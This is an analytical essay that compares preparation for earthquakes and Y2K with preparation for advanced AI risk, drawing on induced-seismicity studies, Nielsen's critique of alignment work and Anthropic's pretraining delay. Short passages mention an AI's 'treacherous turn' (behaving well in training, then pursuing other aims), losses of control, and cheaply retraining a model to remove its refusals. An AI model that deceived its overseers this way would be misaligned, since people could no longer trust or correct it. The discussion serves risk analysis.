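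The case for earthquake codes and Y2K repairs depends on seven features. Earthquakes have a long record, and people don't cause most of them. Engineers understand how they do harm and have tested the remedies. The losses are limited, so people recover and learn from each earthquake. Those who prepare get most of the benefit, and earthquakes don't adapt to stronger buildings. Y2K had most of these features and a fixed date.

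A hazard that lacks one of these features may still be worth preparing for. The missing feature weakens only the premises that depend on it, such as that the event is possible or that preparation would reduce the loss.

### A record of past events

Seismologists can base a forecast on past earthquakes, but nobody has recorded an AI catastrophe. The premise that one is possible therefore has to rest on theory and expert judgement.

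People prepare for some events that no local written account describes. The Cascadia Subduction Zone, off the coast of the Pacific Northwest, last ruptured in January 1700. Geologists pieced the event together from drowned forests and Japanese records of a tsunami. elmerdata gives the USGS estimate of a 10% to 15% chance of another magnitude 9 earthquake there within 50 years. But geologists had physical evidence of the Cascadia earthquake, and no such evidence exists for a disaster that has never happened.

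The absence of disasters can be strong evidence of safety, but only after many comparable trials. *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* (Bommer, 2022) describes about 10,000 wells in western Canada where companies had used high-pressure fluid to fracture shallow rock. Bommer and a colleague found no earthquake of magnitude 3 or more that the wells had probably caused, though other researchers blamed them for a few. If the true rate had been one earthquake per 1,000 wells, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. Even at a rate of 3 per 10,000, the chance would have been only about 5%. There is no comparable record of trials for AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything, so the lack of disasters so far sets no comparable limit on the danger.

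AI has a record of smaller harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents, including car crashes and biased hiring decisions. Seismologists can extrapolate from small earthquakes to large ones because the same process produces both. Nobody has shown that the same process produces small and large AI harms, and a biased hiring program does not look like a small version of a system that escapes human control.

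### Earthquakes that people cause

Californians can't change the chance that the Hayward Fault will slip, but advanced AI will exist only if people build it. Most of the estimated danger to humanity is human-made. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes and about 1 in 6 overall.

Some earthquakes are human-made too, and they show how the right response changes when people control the cause. Oil companies in Oklahoma dispose of the large amounts of salt water their wells bring up by pumping it deep underground. The pressure spreads down to old faults and reduces the friction that holds them in place. *Physics-based forecasting of man-made earthquake hazards in Oklahoma and Kansas* (Langenbruch, Weingarten and Zoback, 2018) reports that north-central Oklahoma and southern Kansas had 943 earthquakes of magnitude 3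 or more in 2015. The recent burst of earthquakes there equaled more than 2,000 years of natural activity. The usual method of hazard analysis assumes a steady rate, so a forecast based on the natural record would have been far too low.

In 2016 the state ordered a 40% cut in the volume pumped in the worst-affected areas. By March 2018 the volume had fallen by about half from its peak, and the number of earthquakes by about 80%. Market forces also discouraged pumping, so the order was not the only cause of these declines. Langenbruch and colleagues found that the chance of an earthquake grows with the square of the rate at which pressure rises, so if the pressure rises half as fast, a quarter as many earthquakes follow.

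Cutting wastewater injection reduced earthquakes slowly. Langenbruch and colleagues forecast a 32% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more in 2018, 24% in 2019 and 19% in 2020, or a 58% chance of at least one over the three years. According to *High density oilfield wastewater disposal causes deeper, stronger, and more persistent earthquakes* (Pollyea, Chapman and colleagues, 2019), pressure beneath the wells may keep rising for more than ten years after a large cut, and the strongest earthquakes may become rarer more slowly than the rest. Earthquake rates also tend to level off without any cuts, but *Growth and stabilization of induced seismicity rates during long-term, low-pressure fluid injection*, which compares several sites, credits the cuts with lowering the rates sooner and further.

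Gas production caused the earthquakes in the Dutch province of Groningen. Companies were extracting about 85 billion cubic metres a year in 1976, and earthquakes began around the late 1980s in a region that had seemed free of them. A magnitude 3.6 earthquake near the village of Huizinge in August 2012 led the public to demand lower production, and the government legislated to phase it out. *Exploring seismic hazard in the Groningen gas field using adaptive kernel smoothing* (2022) reports that output was below 8 billion cubic metres by 2020 and that lower production led to fewer earthquakes. The field closed in October 2023, according to *Incorporation of NAMs dynamic reservoir model into Cox rate-and-state model* (2024).

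In December 2006, engineers in Basel, Switzerland, began pumping water into deep, hot rock to create a source of geothermal energy. An earthquake had destroyed the city in 1356, but the developers had not thoroughly assessed the risk of causing another. Six days after pumping began, the tremors reached magnitude 2.9, the limit the developers had set in advance, even though they had already reduced the flow that day. Tremors above magnitude 3 continued into January 2007. The project ended in December 2009 after a study of the hazard.

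In all three places the main response was to reduce the cause. Bommer calls this "an option that is not available to conventional earthquake engineering". Stronger buildings reduce the damage from each earthquake, while less pumping reduces the number of earthquakes. Suppose that human-caused earthquakes do $10 million of damage a year. Strengthening buildings enough to prevent 60% of the damage would lower this to $4 million. Cutting the number of earthquakes by 80% would lower it to $2 million, provided large earthquakes decline as fast as small ones. Doing both would lower it to $800,000. The case for acting is therefore stronger when people cause the hazard, because they can reduce the hazard itself, and the case for only preparing for it is weaker.

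Reducing the cause of the earthquakes may still cost more than it is worth. Bommer, who was directly involved in the Groningen and Basel cases, thinks the Dutch should have strengthened weak buildings, perhaps while adjusting production, instead of closing the field. He points out that earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or less seldom damage adequately built structures. An earlier paper, *A risk-mitigation approach to the management of induced seismicity*, recommends different responses for different industries. A company that disposes of wastewater makes little profit from it and can look for another site. A gas company can't move the gas, but it may earn enough to pay for stronger buildings. If it doesn't, it may have to abandon the project.

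The analogy with natural earthquakes also still holds for people who have no control over the cause. A family in Oklahoma could not order the oil companies to stop pumping, so strapping down the water heater made sense. Similarly, a country with no large AI company may be able to do little except strengthen its hospitals, banks and computer networks. The analogy fails when the people who create the hazard use it to justify preparation alone.

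### Safety work that adds to the danger

Studying the Hayward Fault does not make it stronger, but elmerdata points out that research on the most advanced AI models generally makes them more capable. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that even work meant to make AI safe can bring catastrophe closer. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

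Nielsen thinks the basic danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would give its users, whether or not it escapes control. Deep knowledge of nature can be used for good or harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligent AI might find a cheap way to kill most of humanity, and a model's refusal to help gives only limited protection. In one test, researchers spent a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available model to make it far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

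Nielsen's main example of safety work that also speeds up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to adjust it. Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s to align AI with human wishes. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, which helped it become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history. That success helped set off the current race to build more powerful systems. Nielsen concludes that alignment work reduces some dangers but leaves governments less time to prepare for the others.

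The disagreement depends on how much alignment work raises the risk of misuse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI escapes control with disastrous results and, independently, a 10% chance that people use it to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 19%. Alignment work cuts the first chance to 5% but hastens the technology, so governments are less ready and the second chance rises. The total falls to about 16% if the second chance rises to 12%, but grows to about 20% if it rises to 16%. The work breaks even if the second chance rises to just under 15%, and nobody has measured how much alignment work raises it.

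Critics answered that abandoning alignment would be absurd. Nielsen replied that alignment work is necessary but not sufficient, and that he thinks companies will do plenty of it anyway because customers want well-behaved products. He would rather see people work on laws, institutions and defences outside the AI companies. But his reply weakens his accusation that alignment researchers speed up AI, because if companies would do the work anyway, one more researcher has little effect on either safety or the pace of AI.

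The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes raised a different objection, that if a single superintelligent system ends up dominating the world, everything depends on whether that system is aligned. Nielsen accepts that alignment would matter greatly in that case. He calls the issue complicated, but thinks the focus on alignment has so far hastened such an outcome while also making it less likely.

Researchers in other fields have sometimes stopped creating a hazard before anyone was hurt. Some biologists had been working towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones and which immune systems might not recognise. In 2024, many of these biologists publicly explained the danger and gave up the work. This is a closer precedent for AI than earthquake codes, although no industry was backing mirror bacteria.

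Fire is another comparison, because people start many fires and one person can do enormous damage with a match. Nielsen cites an estimate that fire cost the United States 1.9% of its output in 2014, with $273 billion spent on protection, about five times the $55 billion lost. Much of the protection is in buildings and public services, and safer matches alone could not have replaced it. Fire is better evidence than earthquakes that a society will spend heavily to guard against a danger its own members cause, though fires are common and seldom threaten a whole country.

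### Anthropic's six-week delay

AI developers can delay the hazard they create, which seismologists cannot do with earthquakes. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to the company's next model (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

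Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better security against model theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader wondered whether the company had just finished training some models and would have paused anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a sham, an employee would probably expose it.

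*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) describes a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The expected effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

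Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build better ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would lose little, since they could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates are uncertain because nobody has been able to test the AI Futures Project's model at the speeds it projects.

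Langenbruch and colleagues found places in Oklahoma where earthquakes were unrelated to the volume of water pumped into the ground nearby, because the pressure came from large wells elsewhere. A single operator there could have stopped pumping without making its neighbours safer, and one AI company's restraint may achieve just as little. But the state could order many operators to cut back at once, while no authority can do that for AI companies in every country.

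A reader of StanislavKrym's post explained the companies' reasoning with rough numbers. Suppose a careful company thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it develops AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. If it stops alone and the rival takes the lead, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points. But each company may believe it is the careful one, and then all of them will keep going even if they would all do better by slowing down together. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

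Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether to pause AI. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the benefits are great. He thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one.

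Slowing AI down also bears on the premise that preparation takes longer than the warning. People can only shorten their preparation for an earthquake, but with AI they can also lengthen the time available. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, makes this case, arguing that safety work takes time and that developers need enough of it at each stage to make the next generation of systems safe.

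### A known mechanism and a tested remedy

Engineers understand both natural and human-caused earthquakes well. Between January 2015 and May 2018, 64 of the 65 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the Oklahoma study area occurred where Langenbruch and colleagues' model gave a yearly chance above 10%. Bommer rejects the precautionary principle for human-caused earthquakes because engineers can model the risk and change it, but he accepts that the principle may often be justified for new technologies with far-reaching effects.

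Theories of AI catastrophe are much less developed. Nielsen compares them with climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström used different simple models and reached opposite conclusions about whether carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen adds that superintelligent AI may be harder to predict than the climate, because it could act in ways people are not clever enough to foresee.

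The premise that preparation would reduce the loss is weaker when nobody knows how the failure would happen. People can't choose a brace for a building without knowing its weak point. But they can sometimes reduce a danger without fully understanding it. Oklahoma's regulators could order less pumping without knowing which fault would slip next. General measures such as backups also help against many different failures. These measures don't depend on knowing the mechanism, but people will find it harder to agree on how much to spend on them when nobody can say how much harm they prevent.

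### Losses that people can recover from

Engineers were able to improve building codes by learning from collapses because each earthquake left most of the country standing. Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophic risks, which harm about a tenth of humanity or more but allow recovery, from existential risks, from which humanity could not recover. They conclude that society has to prevent existential catastrophes instead of reacting to them, because nobody could learn from the mistake afterward.

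Many AI failures would be less severe than the worst case. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, sort losses of control over AI into three degrees. Deviations cause some harm but are relatively easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to stop. A strict loss of control is permanent, as when it ends in human extinction. People could learn from the first two kinds, and engineers might then correct their methods before the third occurred.

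This hope depends on small failures coming before large ones. Companies that pump fluid underground make the same assumption when they use a "traffic light" system. They watch for small earthquakes, reduce pumping when one passes a yellow threshold and stop at a red one. Bommer and a colleague examined 35 such operations, in which earthquakes had sometimes jumped in size with little warning. The largest jump was at most one unit of magnitude in 60% of cases and between one and two units in another 23%. A few jumps were about 2.5 units. In about a quarter of cases, the largest earthquake came after pumping had stopped.

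The record of these jumps lets an operator choose a margin of safety. To avoid a magnitude 4.5 earthquake while allowing for a jump of two units, the operator would have to stop at 2.5, which is California's red threshold. Alberta's is 4.0. Nobody has a similar record for AI, so a company that plans to stop at the first serious warning can't tell how close to disaster it will be by then. This mismatch strengthens the premise that the loss could be very large, but it removes the assurance that people can fix their preparations after the first disaster.

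### A date to work towards

Y2K managers could count back from 1 January 2000 to decide when to start testing. If a danger has no known date, planners can use something like Mosca's rule, but they have to guess how much time is left. Governments can also set deadlines, as the United States has done for its switch to new encryption. These deadlines are much easier to postpone than Y2K's, because no systems fail when they pass.

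The lack of a date weakens the inference from Y2K that a large repair will be finished on time. The premises that the event is possible and that preparation takes time are no weaker without a date, and waiting is, if anything, riskier.

### Who gets the benefit

Companies that repaired their own systems for Y2K got most of the benefit, whereas an AI company pays the whole cost of a safety measure that might protect everyone. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and prevents an expected loss of $20 billion worldwide, of which the company would bear $500 million. The expected net gain to the world is $19 billion, but the company can expect to lose $500 million by paying for the measure.

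The contrast is only partial. Some of a retrofit's benefit goes to tenants and neighbours, and AI companies gain customers by making products that behave well. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract good recruits and competitors copy their practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices they cited. But he admits that although a leading company has more influence on its competitors, its lead also speeds up the whole field. Recruits and customers also can't reward safety measures they can't see.

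People usually tolerate less risk when others impose it on them. Bommer notes that the public accepts natural hazards more readily than hazards created by an industry. This makes it less surprising that Groningen's residents wanted the gas wells closed, while Californians, who face much larger earthquakes, want stronger buildings.

When the benefits of preparing are shared, every premise of the five-step argument can be true even if nobody has a sufficient reason to pay. Earthquake codes show that governments can require private spending, but voluntary retrofits are weak evidence that companies will pay to protect the public.

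### Hazards that adapt

Suppose a town has ten weak buildings and strengthens nine of them. If an earthquake strikes one building at random, there is a 10% chance that it hits the weak one. An attacker who knows which building is still weak will choose it every time, so strengthening the other nine gives no protection.

Computer criminals look for gaps in defenses, viruses can evolve to escape immunity, and an AI system might do something similar. Grey and Segerie describe the fear of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during training and pursues different aims once it is powerful enough. A test would not reveal such a system, whereas a faulty payroll program failed in the same way whether the year 2000 had arrived or a programmer had set the clock forward.

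Defenders can adapt too, and attackers have limited money and skill, so an imperfect defence may still stop most of them. Preparation can therefore still reduce the loss, but the defence has to keep changing. Someone who protects a computer network has to keep looking for the next weakness, unlike the owner of a retrofitted house, who can leave the bolts alone for decades.

### Five hazards compared

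The table shows whether each hazard has the features that support preparation for earthquakes or Y2K. "Encryption" here means the danger that someone breaks the codes now in use.

| Feature | Earthquakes | Y2K | Encryption | Pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of past events | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| People do not cause it | Mostly | No | No | Disputed | No |
| Known mechanism and tested remedy | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Partly | Disputed |
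| Limited loss that people can learn from | Yes | Disputed | Partly | Disputed | Disputed |
| Known date | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Benefit goes to whoever prepares | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Disputed |
| Does not adapt to the defence | Yes | Yes | No | No | Disputed |

Like AI, Y2K was human-made, and programmers dealt with it by removing the fault. But nobody profited from adding more two-digit years in 1999, while companies expect to profit from building more capable AI. Older encryption codes have failed before, though no quantum computer has yet broken the ones in wide use. A business can recover from a breach, but it can't make stolen information secret again.

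The disputed entries depend on these questions:

- Do people cause pandemics? Most past ones probably began in animals, but Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century and from natural ones at 1 in 10,000.
- Will the new encryption hold? Experts know of no practical attack on it, but nobody can yet test it against a large quantum computer.
- Were the possible losses from Y2K limited? Quiggin thought organisations could have repaired most faults afterwards, while Thomas feared too many failures at once.
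- Are pandemic losses limited? The world recovered from the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, but an engineered disease could be worse.
- Does anyone understand how AI would cause a catastrophe, and how to prevent it? Narayanan and Kapoor expect familiar safety methods to work, while Nielsen thinks the theory is still at an early stage.
- Could people recover from an AI disaster? They could from the lesser losses of control that Stix and colleagues describe, so the dispute is about whether the permanent kind is possible and whether a lesser one would come first.
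- Do AI companies benefit from their own safety work? They do when it makes a product better, but much less when it guards against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.
- Will AI adapt to defences? Criminals who use it will, but experts disagree about whether an AI system would do so in pursuit of its own aims.
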